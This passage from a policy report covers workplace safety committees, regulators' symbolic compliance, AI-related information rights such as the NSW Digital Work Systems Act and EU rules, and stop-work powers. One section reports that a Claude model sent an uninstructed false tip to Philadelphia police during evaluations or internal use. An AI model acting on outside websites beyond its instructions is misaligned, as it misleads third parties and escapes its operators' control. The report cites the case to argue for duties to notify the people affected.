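California has better evidence on what happens when inspectors do turn up but look mainly at documents. Since July 1991, the state has required every employer to run a programme to prevent injuries and to put it in writing. The rule is about safety programmes rather than committees, but a good committee would carry out or check many of the same duties, such as looking for hazards, getting them fixed, investigating accidents and making sure workers receive training.

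Inspectors could cite an employer for having no programme, which usually meant having no written document. The fine for this was about $150, according to Insurance Journal's *Study: California Workplace Safety Program Only Superficially Enforced* (2012). They could also cite an employer for a specific failure, such as not training workers or not investigating an injury.

*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2011), a study for the American research organisation RAND, found that about a quarter of all inspections led to a citation under the rule, but only about 5 per cent led to one for a specific failure. Senior officials told the researchers that inspectors often asked only whether the employer had a written document.

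The researchers compared death rates in California with those in other states and found no improvement after the rule took effect. They gave this little weight because many other things affect a state's death rate. They then looked at how safe employers had been before their inspections. In two of three sets of records, employers without a written programme had been safer than those who had fully complied with the rule. Employers with specific failures, especially in training and accident investigation, had been less safe. Training failures were therefore a better guide to danger than a missing document.

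The researchers mainly tested whether injuries fell after a citation. They found no effect where inspectors had cited only the lack of a written programme, but the injury rate fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years where inspectors had cited specific failures. For a workplace with 100 employees, this means about one fewer injury each year. In the October 2011 draft, the largest fall, 44 per cent, came after citations for failing to train workers.

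These results have some weaknesses. The fall appeared in federal injury records, which mainly cover workplaces with 40 or more employees in manufacturing and a few other industries. A second set of records, from the state's workers' compensation system, showed no effect from any citation, but it had large gaps because employers faced no penalty for failing to report.

Some of the fall in injuries might also have happened without a citation. Employers cited for specific failures had unusually bad records beforehand, and such years tend to be followed by more normal ones. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out the year of the inspection and by analysing inspections that no accident had triggered, where injuries still fell by 22 per cent. The fines for lacking a written programme were small, so part of the difference may be due to the size of the penalty rather than what the inspector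 examined.

Even if the whole effect is real, it reached few workplaces. California inspected 8,000 to 10,000 workplaces a year out of more than 700,000. If 5 per cent of those inspections led to a specific citation, that would be 400 to 500 workplaces a year, or fewer than one in a thousand. Other employers do not seem to have taken much notice, because inspectors on first visits found missing written programmes about as often as they had 20 years earlier. Mendeloff called the effects "real, but not very large" in Medical Xpress (2012), and thought this was mainly because inspectors often did not look beyond the document.

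### Starting from the hazard

Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for hazards as usual and, on finding one, ask the manager how the safety programme allowed it to appear. British inspectors already do much the same with the risk assessments that employers there must carry out, so a polished assessment is little help to an employer who cannot explain why a machine is unguarded.

For the hospital's patient-ranking software, an inspector could pick five seriously ill patients who had waited too long and ask when the committee learned about each one, what it recommended and what the hospital did. The inspector would learn far more this way than from a folder of minutes, but each visit would take longer, so the same number of inspectors would make fewer visits. Mendeloff and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They hope that better safety programmes would outlast the effect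 of an ordinary penalty, which typically fades after a year or two, but they have no evidence of this yet.

### Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of why employers and regulators both settle for the appearance of compliance. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) examines American civil rights law, which bans discrimination at work in very general terms. Employers had to decide for themselves how to comply, and they created policies, grievance procedures and special offices. They tried many responses at first, and the ones that best displayed an effort to tackle discrimination spread, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast about her earlier articles.

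Lawyers and personnel specialists helped these arrangements spread, and managers ran them in ways that protected their own freedom to decide. Judges then began to treat having a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. By that stage, employers had largely defined what the law required of them. Edelman calls this the "endogeneity" of law, meaning that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

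California fits the theory well if inspectors take the place of judges. The rule called for an "effective" programme, but inspectors often accepted a written document, which is much easier to check than effectiveness. Ontario is an even stronger example because inspectors there treated the existence of a committee as a reason not to step in.

The theory works less well elsewhere. It assumes that the law is vague, but Bangladesh's committee rules are detailed down to the number of seats, and many committees still did very little. Detailed rules about seats and minutes may make symbolic compliance easier, since they give employers a complete list of formalities to tick off. In Bangladesh and Pennsylvania, much of the trouble was that firms simply broke the rules, skipping risk assessments or training that were clearly required. Budget cuts and ignorance of the law explain much of what went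 wrong in Ontario's hospitals.

The difference affects the remedy. If a firm skips legally required training, an inspector can order it to provide that training. But if the firm has met every written requirement and the hazard remains, the requirements need to change, because checking them more often will not help.

A symbolic committee may still be worth having. In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, Albiston asks when symbolic structures might become effective. Boudreau's experiment suggests that outside pressure can make them so. The buyers could act quickly because the committees already existed.

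### Willing managers and outside pressure

Defenders of advisory committees reply that a committee doesn't need formal powers if managers want to make the workplace safer, because such managers mainly lack information, which the committee can supply. Boden and colleagues found some support for this in Massachusetts. In nine of the 13 firms, at least one person said that the committee could only suggest or recommend. Yet 94 per cent of those interviewed across all 13 thought the committee had improved health and safety, although over a third described the improvements as slight.

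Members tended to rate their committees as more effective in firms with committed managers (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match). The link between ratings and the number of formal powers was weaker, at 0.43, and with so few firms it could be due to chance. Members were also rating their own committees, and any improvements may have come from the managers rather than the committees. But the results from Ontario and from Boudreau's better-managed factories fit the same pattern, so the defenders are probably right that advice can help a willing employer.

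They are less convincing on whether this is enough. Lawmakers impose committees largely because of unwilling employers, and even a sympathetic manager may lose interest when the repair is expensive. Willingness also depends partly on what happens to employers who refuse. Boden and colleagues point out that managers generally dislike outside intervention. If managers expect the safety agency to respond to workers' complaints, they have a reason to settle matters with the committee first. Outside enforcement can therefore strengthen an advisory committee even if no inspector ever visits, as long as managers believe one would come.

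Workers can also help inspectors by telling them where to look. This is valuable in a place like California, where the average workplace could expect an inspection only once every 70 to 90 years. Sojourner and Yang studied American workplaces where unions had narrowly won the vote to represent staff. *Health and Safety Reps in COVID-19* reports that they found these victories led to more enforcement, including more complaints from workers' representatives and more inspections in response. Because a few votes decided these elections, the winning and losing workplaces were probably similar beforehand, which makes this stronger evidence than most on the subject. But the finding is about unions, and a committee without one may be less ready to complain.

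Pressure can come from arbitrators as well as inspectors. According to Egarian, when management in Philadelphia ignores a committee's recommendation, the transport workers' union takes it to an arbitrator under a fast-track procedure. The committee remains advisory, but ignoring it can lead to a ruling by someone management does not control.

### Signs of a working committee

The most useful evidence on how to recognise a working committee comes from *Characteristics of effective health and safety committees* (Morse, Bracker and colleagues, 2013), which compared survey answers from 380 committee members at 176 manufacturing workplaces with rates of workers' compensation claims. The average committee had about nine members, who together spent 1,167 hours a year on its business. That time was worth roughly $40,500, a large expense if the committee is only a formality.

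Injury rates were lower where the committee's action items were corrected faster, where it planned safety training, and where it focused on ergonomics (fitting tasks and equipment to people's bodies). Rates were higher where managers and hourly workers on the committee disagreed more about how safe the workplace was. The table lists these signs alongside others that seem reasonable but have less evidence.

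| Sign | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Short time to fix a reported hazard | Lower injury rates in Morse and colleagues |
| Planning for safety training | Lower injury rates in Morse and colleagues; results from California and Pennsylvania also favour training |
| Attention to ergonomics | Lower injury rates in Morse and colleagues |
| Managers and workers agree on how safe the workplace is | Bigger disagreements went with higher injury rates in Morse and colleagues |
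| Regular review of many kinds of safety record | Members rated the committee more effective in Boden and colleagues; no injury data |
| Large share of recommendations answered with reasons | Plausible only |
| Ordinary workers can name a committee member | Plausible only |
| Expensive hazards reach the agenda and lead to spending | Plausible only |
| The committee already knew about hazards that an inspector finds | Plausible only |
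| Frequent or long meetings | No link with members' ratings in Boden and colleagues |

Even the signs linked to injury rates may not cause them. A workplace with few hazards, for example, has a short list of repairs and can finish it quickly. Morse and colleagues say that finding out which comes first would require studies that follow committees over time.

Managers could also manipulate some of these signs once an inspector started to count them. A committee that reports only minor faults, such as loose door handles, will have a short average repair time. It would help to count serious hazards separately and record how long the oldest one has been waiting. A hospital could answer every recommendation about its ranking software with the same sentence about limited resources. Someone would need to read a sample of the answers and check whether the promised changes had reached the morning list.

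## Information rights: what a committee may see, and when

An AI committee depends more than a factory committee on what the law lets it demand, because its members can see far less of software by looking. Members of a factory committee can walk over to a machine and see whether the guard is in place. A hospital's AI committee can check whether a promised change reached the morning list only if someone shows it the list and the records behind it.

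An information right has several parts, and a gap in one can make the others useless. Lawmakers have to decide who may ask, what the operator must show, how early and in what form, who must keep it secret, and what happens if the operator refuses. Suppose a hospital must give its committee all relevant information about an update. If the hospital can deliver it a month later, in a 900-page file that members may not discuss with their colleagues, the committee gains very little.

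### What a safety committee may ask for

New South Wales, Australia, has both an established information right for safety committees and a new law on AI at work. The information right is in NSW Legislation's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* (2011), described here in its August 2025 version. Five workers, or one safety representative, can require an employer to set up a committee within two months. At least half of its members must be workers the employer did not nominate.

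The employer must give this committee access to the information it has about hazards and about workers' health and safety. The committee does not have to suspect a breach or explain why it is asking. A company that refuses can be fined up to 607 penalty units (about A$77,900), and an individual up to 121 (about A$15,500). Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional comparison table maximum monetary penalties 2026-27* (2026) lists a unit under this law as A$128.36.

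Confidentiality rules keep some material from the committee altogether. The employer must not show the committee personal or medical information about a worker without that worker's consent, unless nobody could reasonably work out who the person is. Deleting names may not be enough, because a table of response times for a ward with three nurses could identify all three. The maximum fine is the same for showing too much as for showing too little, which gives a cautious employer some reason to withhold information.

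The section on committees does not specify when or in what form the employer must hand over information. A separate duty to consult workers about changes that may affect their safety partly makes up for the missing deadline. The more serious limit for AI is that the right covers only information the employer has. A hospital may have little more than a login and a sales brochure for its ranking software.

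### The Digital Work Systems Act 2026

New South Wales passed its law on AI at work on 12 February 2026, and it received assent six days later, according to NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025). HCAMag's *NSW's digital work laws spark fierce battle over AI, safety and union power* reported a vote of 20 to 17. The NSW Government presented the bill as a response to a parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2022 after 53 submissions and seven public hearings.

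The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also listed software, but legislators removed it because it could have covered email and messaging, according to the law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The definition is still very wide, since a spreadsheet formula that assigns shifts is arguably an algorithm.

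Employers will have two new duties, both limited to what is reasonably practicable. One is general and requires them to ensure that their use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The other concerns systems that allocate work, such as an app that sends drivers their next delivery. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) lists four risks that an employer must consider when it uses such a system:

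- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

A hospital that used its ranking software to assign cases to specialists would have to consider whether it was giving them too much work. But the four risks concern how the hospital treats its staff, so considering them would not help a seriously ill patient whom the software had ranked too low.

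The new power to inspect a digital work system belongs to union officials who hold a safety entry permit, and committees have no equivalent. An official must first reasonably suspect a breach of safety law that affects a current or potential member of the union. The official can then require "reasonable assistance" from the employer in opening and examining any such system connected with the suspicion. A committee can request information without suspecting a breach, but it may receive only documents. Officials may struggle to find grounds for suspicion without having seen the system, and a committee could help by passing on what its members have noticed.

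The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, which is slower than for other hazards. A permit holder looking into a suspected breach on a building site can generally enter first and give notice afterwards, while inspecting employee records requires at least 24 hours' notice. An employer can use the notice period to separate private data from the rest, but could also use it to change a setting. Requiring employers to preserve the system's logs as soon as they receive notice would reduce that risk.

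The power is also less new than the public debate makes it seem. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that permit holders already had the right to inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. The employer's duty to help is new. It is still a real gain, because an official cannot inspect much of a rostering system without a password or someone to explain the screen.

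An employer who refuses access without a reasonable excuse faces the same maximum fines as one who withholds information from a committee. (Mallesons gives lower figures, A$66,770 and A$13,310, because the firm values a penalty unit at A$110.) Employers need not give access if that would break another state or federal law. Either side can ask for an inspector to help settle a dispute, and the state's Industrial Relations Commission can mediate or arbitrate.

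Most of the Act had not taken effect by June 2026. Only the provisions needed to prepare guidelines and review the law began at assent, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The access power and both new duties can start no sooner than one month after the regulator publishes guidelines on how permit holders may use the power. The regulator planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, then four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. In June it still had no start date.

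Even after that date, the guidelines may cover only some kinds of workplace. Mallesons thinks permit holders cannot enter any other workplace to inspect digital systems until guidelines cover it. That is hard to reconcile with the regulator's statement that permit holders already had a right to inspect, and a tribunal may have to decide.

The law could also change before anyone uses it. The opposition parties have promised to repeal it if they win the next state election, due in March 2027. The state must review it if Australia's national model safety laws start to cover the same issues. A review of those model laws, released in October 2026, recommended stronger consultation rights and a national strategy on AI, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from the ACTU, the country's main union federation.

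### Privacy, scope and the replies

Business groups object mainly to how much a permit holder might see. Business Council of Australia's *NSW Government gives unions new digital power to access every workplace* warned that officials could access internal emails, payroll, health records and customer databases. Ten industry bodies made much the same complaint in a joint statement, according to techpartner.news' *Industry hits back at NSW's digital access bill for unions*. The Business Council also cited a poll of 1,021 NSW workers and voters, in which 75 per cent worried about exposure of personal data and 5 per cent thought unions should investigate workplace technology. The Business Council is a lobby group and published those figures during a political fight, and answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording.

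*New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood, 2026), written for the employers' group Business NSW, gives the most concrete version of the objection. Builders often run their whole business through one portal. A union official who opens it to check how the builder allocates work might also learn that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, or what margin the builder makes on wages. The union may be negotiating pay with the same builder, where both facts would be useful, and Greenwood points out that the official can't unsee them.

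*NSW's new digital work systems laws* (2026), by the law firm Lander & Rogers, adds some practical difficulties. In the firm's view, officials may need little evidence to form a suspicion, 48 hours is short, and a system used in several states may fall under several privacy laws. The employer may also find it hard to separate confidential data from the relevant data.

The state's treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, replied that officials could not go on a fishing expedition, because the system must be relevant to the suspected breach and the regulator would decide what they could see. The relevance requirement partly answers the objection by limiting which systems an official may open, but a single relevant portal can still hold a lot of irrelevant data. Mark Morey of Unions NSW said that businesses using these tools responsibly had "nothing to fear", according to OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work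 Systems Act 2026*. This reply is weaker because a responsible business can still hold its customers' medical details.

Existing law offers better safeguards than either reply. Australia's Privacy Act governs what officials do with personal information they obtain, and an official who exercises the power improperly can lose the permit. The guidelines could add others. For example, the employer could open the system and show the official the relevant screens, or export only the roster and the rules that produced it. A builder could then show how it had allocated shifts without revealing its margins.

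Business NSW proposed a simpler solution in *Heavy‑Handed AI Rules Set to Slug NSW Business*: let only government inspectors open these systems. It pointed out that the state had recently appointed 51 new inspectors. This would remove the conflict of interest, because inspectors have no wage negotiation to win. But access would then depend on inspectors, who were too few in California and too passive in Ontario during SARS. Supervised access for permit holders seems a better compromise, with inspectors available when the two sides cannot agree on what is relevant.

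### Learning of a plan before it is final

The access power in New South Wales applies after someone suspects a breach, when the system is usually already running. By then the employer has paid for the software and trained staff to use it, and is less likely to change its mind. European laws place more emphasis on early information. A dispute at Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company, also concerns timing.

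Germany's Works Constitution Act requires an employer to inform the works council "in good time" about planned work processes, expressly including the use of AI since 2021. The employer must supply the necessary documents and discuss the plan early enough for the council's objections to affect it. An employer who fails to inform the council can be fined up to €10,000, an amount a large company could easily absorb.

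The stronger protection comes from a different clause, which requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing technical systems for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. A council that does not understand a system can withhold agreement, so an employer who wants a quick decision has a good reason to explain the system properly.

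The agreement clause protects employees from surveillance but not from other harms, such as the wrong answers an AI tool might give them. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The staff used their own accounts through a web browser, so the employer could not see who had used the tool, when or for what. The court found that the employer was not monitoring anyone through the tool and so did not need the council's agreement.

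German law also treats confidentiality differently from the New South Wales rule on committees. Works council members may see business secrets, but they can face criminal charges for passing on anything the employer has expressly marked as secret. The council can therefore use the evidence, but a member may know why a system is unsafe and be unable to explain it fully to the people who voted for her.

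In French companies with at least 50 employees, management must consult the social and economic committee before introducing new technology. The employer or the employer's representative chairs the committee, and elected staff sit on it. The committee normally has one month to give an opinion, or two if it calls in an expert. If it gives none, the law counts its opinion as negative, but the employer may go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

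On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's AI tools because the company had begun using them before it finished consulting its committee. The company called this a pilot phase, but the judge found that employees were already using the tools, so their introduction had begun. The suspension was to last until the consultation ended, with a financial penalty if the company disobeyed. This was an interim order from a lower court, and it did not decide whether the tools were safe. But it closed a loophole, since an employer could otherwise call almost any early use a pilot.

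The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 has the most detailed list of what workers' representatives may see. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery services. These companies must give representatives comprehensive information about the systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them, including the categories of data the systems use, the main factors behind a decision and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending a worker's account. They must provide this information in writing and in plain language before they introduce a system, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever the representatives ask.

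The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of these systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. In a court case, a judge can order a platform to disclose confidential evidence and can take steps to protect it. This is a more useful way to handle trade secrets than letting the company decide what to withhold.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country has done so, workers' representatives there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The directive also doesn't cover ordinary employers, so a nurse's representative has no right under it to know how the hospital's software ranks patients, even though a courier's representative may be entitled to know which factors decide who gets the next delivery.

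### New York's missing list

New York City set up a task force in 2018 to recommend how to oversee the automated systems its agencies used to make decisions about people. Local Law 49 of 2018 required the members to include experts in fairness and transparency and people from charities that represented residents affected by the systems. City officials also took part, so the task force was close to a joint committee.

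The task force had no right to see the systems. An earlier version of the bill would have made agencies publish the source code of their algorithms and let the public test them. The law that passed only required the task force to make recommendations, and it exempted agencies from disclosing proprietary information or anything that might interfere with police work. The city never gave the task force a full list of the systems in use.

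In April 2019, two members of the task force, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, told the City Council that it could not do its job without information about real systems. Members spent much of their time debating what counted as an automated decision system, because the legal definition was wide enough to include some ordinary spreadsheets. The final report, published in November 2019, contained mostly general recommendations. The following month, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, published a critical alternative report, *Confronting Black Boxes*.

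Without knowing which systems the city used, members could not recommend fixes for particular systems or start with the most dangerous ones, such as one that might influence whether officials remove a child from a family. Better information would not have guaranteed a better result, though, because the city could have ignored detailed recommendations as easily as general ones.

The difficulty of making a list was probably exaggerated. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires New York City agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. A list of names, purposes and suppliers reveals few trade secrets, and a committee can use it to decide which systems to examine more closely. New South Wales could run into the same argument over definitions, because its law is at least as broad. One solution is to list every system that affects a decision about a person and require detailed disclosure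 only for those that can do serious harm.

### What only the developer knows

In most workplaces the employer is the right person to ask, but the deployer of an AI system may lack the information even if it is willing to answer. A hospital can tell its committee how many patients the ranking software scored last month and how often specialists changed the order, but only the developer may know how the software performed in tests at other hospitals.

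A right that covers only what the employer has will therefore produce very little, even if the employer withholds nothing. Permit holders in New South Wales have slightly broader powers. With notice, they may enter another workplace to inspect documents that the employer does not hold but that are relevant to a suspected breach. This power could reach a developer with an office in Sydney, but probably not one whose records and staff are all in California.

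The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the developer of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover its expected accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. An employer must also tell workers' representatives before using such a system at work. These duties are among the last parts of the Act to take effect. They would give the hospital more information, which a committee could then request.

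Developers may object that disclosure would help their competitors, and this is sometimes a fair concern. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers.

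METR had seen this evidence, so the arrangement was far better than the one in New York. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But everyone else has to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot check. A committee could accept similar terms for genuine trade secrets if an expert it trusts, paid by someone other than the developer, sees the full material. The expert should also be free to tell members what kind of evidence is missing and whether it would change the conclusion.

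Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold news of an incident from the people it affected. In July 2026 a Claude model, Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had not instructed it to do so. The tip went to spam, and the company told the police about it roughly two months later. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case in a wider account of actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

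The Philadelphia police had not bought the model, had no contract with Anthropic and had no reason to suspect that an AI system had written to them. People in that position cannot use a right to information that they must ask for, so developers should have to notify affected parties without being asked.

Even a duty to notify would not have prevented all of the delay, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. An AI committee should therefore ask how the developer looks for incidents as well as what it has found, since an incident log can be empty simply because nobody was checking.

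### A disclosure list

A general right to "relevant information" can lead to an argument over every request. A short standing list of items that the operator must disclose without being asked would leave less to argue about. The table lists five such items for a system like the hospital's ranking software. The deadlines are suggestions, since no one appears to have tested which ones work best.

| Item | What the committee receives | When |
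|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system decides or recommends, about whom, and who can overrule it | Before the hospital signs the contract |
| Test results by group | Error rates for the main groups of patients, with the number of cases in each | Before first use and after each major change |
| Incident log | Each serious error, with the dates on which it happened, someone noticed it and the committee heard of it | Within two working days for serious harm, otherwise monthly |
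| Notice of model changes | What will change, why, and test results for the old and new versions | 30 days ahead, or at once for an urgent security fix |
| Targets set for staff | Quotas, time limits and any measure of how often staff overrule the system | Before they take effect |

The purpose is worth writing down, even if it seems obvious, because a system's use can change over time. A hospital might buy software to help specialists find urgent cases and a year later use the same scores to decide which patients can go without an appointment. The original tests would provide little evidence about how safe that is. With the purpose on record, the committee can treat the new use as a change and ask for new tests.

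Test results need to be broken down by group because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the software correctly marks 900 out of 1,000 seriously ill patients as urgent, a success rate of 90 per cent. If 900 of those patients speak the hospital's main language and the software finds 855 of them, its success rate for that group is 95 per cent. It has then found only 45 of the other 100:

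(855 + 45) ÷ 1,000 = 90%

An overall figure could hide the fact that a system misses more than half of the patients in a smaller group. When a group is very small, chance can distort the result and committee members might be able to identify individual patients. The hospital can deal with both problems by combining several months of results before showing them to the committee.

It would help the committee see where a delay arose if the incident log recorded the dates when an incident happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the developer reported it. In the Philadelphia case, these dates would have separated the time Anthropic took to discover the false tip from the time it took to tell the police. Slow discovery calls for better monitoring, while the remedy for slow reporting is a stricter duty to report.

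Notice of changes matters because a system that passed its tests in March may behave differently in April. Safe Work Australia similarly says in its workplace guidance that changing an existing AI system may introduce or change safety risks, according to Food Processing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* (July 2026). The hospital can give 30 days' notice only if the developer gives it at least that much. It should require this notice in the purchase contract, along with access to test results and incident reports, because its bargaining power is greatest before it signs. A small clinic may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, which is one reason to impose them on developers by law.

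Targets for staff are easy to overlook because they are not part of the software. A hospital may tell its committee that specialists are free to ignore the ranking. But if it also expects each specialist to clear 40 cases before lunch, and managers question anyone who changes the order too often, few will use that freedom. The developer would not know about the target, and the committee could read every technical document without finding it.

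The hospital should also face a consequence if it refuses to supply an item on the list. It could have seven working days to supply a missing item or explain in writing why it cannot, the same period that Bangladesh's 2015 rules gave employers to act on a recommendation. After that, the committee could take the matter to an inspector or arbitrator with the power to see the disputed material. If the hospital blames the developer, its explanation should name the document it requested from the developer and the date it did so, so that the inspector knows whom to ask next.

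## The power to stop work, and the power to stop an AI system

Some hazards can injure people before an inspector arrives, so several countries let workers or their representatives halt dangerous work first and argue about it afterwards. Official figures from Sweden suggest that people rarely use this power, and nobody seems to have measured how many injuries it prevents. A similar power to stop an AI system would suit one that fails suddenly and visibly. If a system does harm slowly, an order with a deadline or a partial restriction will usually be more useful than shutting it down.

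### The legal forms

The table compares powers in Ontario, Australia and Sweden. Australian states have their own safety laws, but most follow one national model.

| Power | Who can use it | When | If the employer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (Ontario) | Any worker, for their own work | The worker has reason to believe that equipment, the workplace or a threat of violence is likely to endanger them | An inspector investigates and decides as soon as practicable |
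| Joint stoppage (Ontario) | Two trained committee members, one from each side | A breach of safety law creates a danger, and delay could seriously endanger a worker | Work continues unless an inspector orders a stop |
| Direction to cease work (most of Australia) | A trained safety representative | Reasonable concern about a serious risk from immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard | Either side can ask for an inspector |
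| Improvement notice (most of Australia) | A trained safety representative | Reasonable belief that someone is breaking safety law | The employer has seven days to ask for an inspector's review |
| Representative's stop (Sweden) | A safety representative | Immediate and serious danger to workers' lives or health | The authority rules, normally after an inspection the same or next day |

A worker in Ontario who refuses a job must immediately tell the supervisor why. The Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Part V* explains that the employer must then investigate at once, together with the worker and, where there is a committee, one of its worker members. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to think the job is dangerous, an inspector decides. In the meantime, the employer can give the job to someone else, but only after telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it. Algonquin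 College's procedure for its Ontario workplace, *Work Refusals and Work Stoppages* (2013), requires a certified committee member to be present when that person is told.

Hospital staff in Ontario have a narrower right to refuse work. They cannot refuse when the danger is a normal part of the job, or when refusing would directly endanger someone else's life, health or safety. For instance, a nurse cannot leave a patient in the middle of an emergency.

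A refusal covers only the worker's own job, while Ontario's joint stoppage can halt a whole operation. It depends on certified members, who are committee members with extra safety training. When one of them suspects danger, the supervisor must investigate. If the member still sees a danger, a certified member from the other side investigates too, and if both agree, they can order the employer to stop. Mondaq's *Safety First* calls this a "bilateral work stoppage". In practice, workers need someone from management to agree when stopping will cost management money. Ontario's labour board can let one certified member act alone at a workplace where the joint procedure does not protect people well enough, and an employer can also accept this voluntarily.

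An Australian safety representative can act alone to stop work but must first have taken a five-day course, according to SafeWork NSW. The representative must also try to settle the matter with the employer first, unless the risk is too urgent. Tasmania's *Work Health and Safety Act 2012* allows this only when there is a serious risk "emanating from an immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". On this wording, the exposure must be happening or about to happen, but the illness can come years later, as with asbestos dust. In New South Wales, the risk can be psychological as well as physical.

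Two Australian states have versions of the power to stop work that matter for AI. In Victoria, a threat to anyone's health or safety can justify a stop, not only a threat to workers. If the employer and the representative cannot agree on a stop, either can order it, as OHS Reps' *Part 7, Division 8* sets out. Under Queensland's *Work Health and Safety and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024*, the representative no longer tells workers to stop directly, but gives a written notice to the business, which must tell them to stop.

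The improvement notice deals with less urgent breaches. A representative who has tried to resolve the problem can order the employer to fix it by a date at least eight days away. If the employer asks for a review, the notice is suspended until an inspector confirms, changes or cancels it. An employer who neither complies nor asks for a review commits an offence, so employers cannot ignore a notice as they can an ordinary committee recommendation.

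In Sweden, a safety representative who stops work tells the employer and puts the reasons in writing. According to *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, a guide from the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket), if the employer agrees about the danger, the two sides fix the problem and work resumes once the representative considers it safe. An employer who disagrees must call the authority, which either prohibits the work or lets it restart. Either side can appeal the decision within three weeks. Because the work stays stopped until the authority rules, the employer has an incentive to call quickly.

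All three places forbid employers to punish people for using these powers. If a worker in Ontario complains of a reprisal, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Unions Tasmania's *Right to cease or refuse unsafe work* points to similar protection for Australian workers and representatives. A Swedish representative is not liable for losses that a stop causes and can claim damages from an employer who retaliates. *Vara skyddsombud* (2025), a handbook from the Swedish union Akavia, lists further protection for representatives at workplaces with a collective agreement. These rules help after a reprisal, but a worker on a short contract may never find out why the employer did not renew it.

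### How often representatives stop work

Arbetsmiljöverket handled 112 stops by safety representatives in 2025, up from 76 in 2024 and the highest number in five years. Health and social care accounted for 36 of the 2025 cases, education for 19 and transport for 12. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment.

That is very few for a country with about 96,000 safety representatives, or roughly one case a year for every 860 of them. The number of representatives comes mostly from union figures for 2023. The true number of stops must be higher, because an employer who accepts a stop does not need to call the authority.

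The figures also don't show how often the authority agreed with the representative. It carried out 51 inspections in these cases. In many of the others, it got the two sides to find a solution themselves, and sometimes it decided from documents and phone calls. When the two sides reached a solution, the stop may have been fully justified, or the representative may have backed down.

Swedish representatives use a slower procedure about four times as often. They ask the employer to fix or investigate a problem, and the employer must reply without delay and act within a reasonable time. If that fails, the representative can ask the authority to rule. The authority received 469 such requests in 2025. According to Norstedts Juridik's *Det är krig säger chefen till skyddsombudet*, the law sets these time limits because some employers do not take representatives' demands seriously.

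### Threat, abuse and fear

Supporters of stop powers can easily explain the low numbers. A manager who knows that a representative could halt the production line has a good reason to repair a faulty machine guard before that happens. On this view, the power works mainly as a threat, so a low count is a sign of success.

The count would also be low if people were afraid to use the power. Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024) examined why Swedes hesitate to become safety representatives, partly through focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. The union groups said that insecure jobs and fear of falling out with managers and colleagues discouraged people. Some workers worried that they would be seen as troublemakers and lose their jobs as a result. The groups were discussing the role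 in general, but people who fear conflict are unlikely to be bolder about stopping work, the most confrontational thing a representative can do.

Employers have the opposite worry, that representatives will use safety as a pretext to stop work during disputes about pay or staffing. This surely happens sometimes. But even if all 112 Swedish cases were unjustified, they would involve about one representative in a thousand, and the authority normally inspects within a day. In Ontario, employers can also complain to the labour board that a certified member stopped work recklessly or in bad faith, and the board can take away the member's certification. A single bad stop can still be expensive at a large site, so fast review matters to employers as much as to workers.

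Fear looks like a bigger problem than abuse, judging by the Swedish figures. The power to stop work plausibly works as a threat, but this is unproven. Researchers could test it by comparing how quickly employers fix hazards in workplaces where representatives can stop work and in similar ones where they can only complain. There is better evidence that actually stopping work changes an employer's mind. The mechanics in Massachusetts got their asbestos enclosures only after they refused to work on brakes.

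### Applying the power to software

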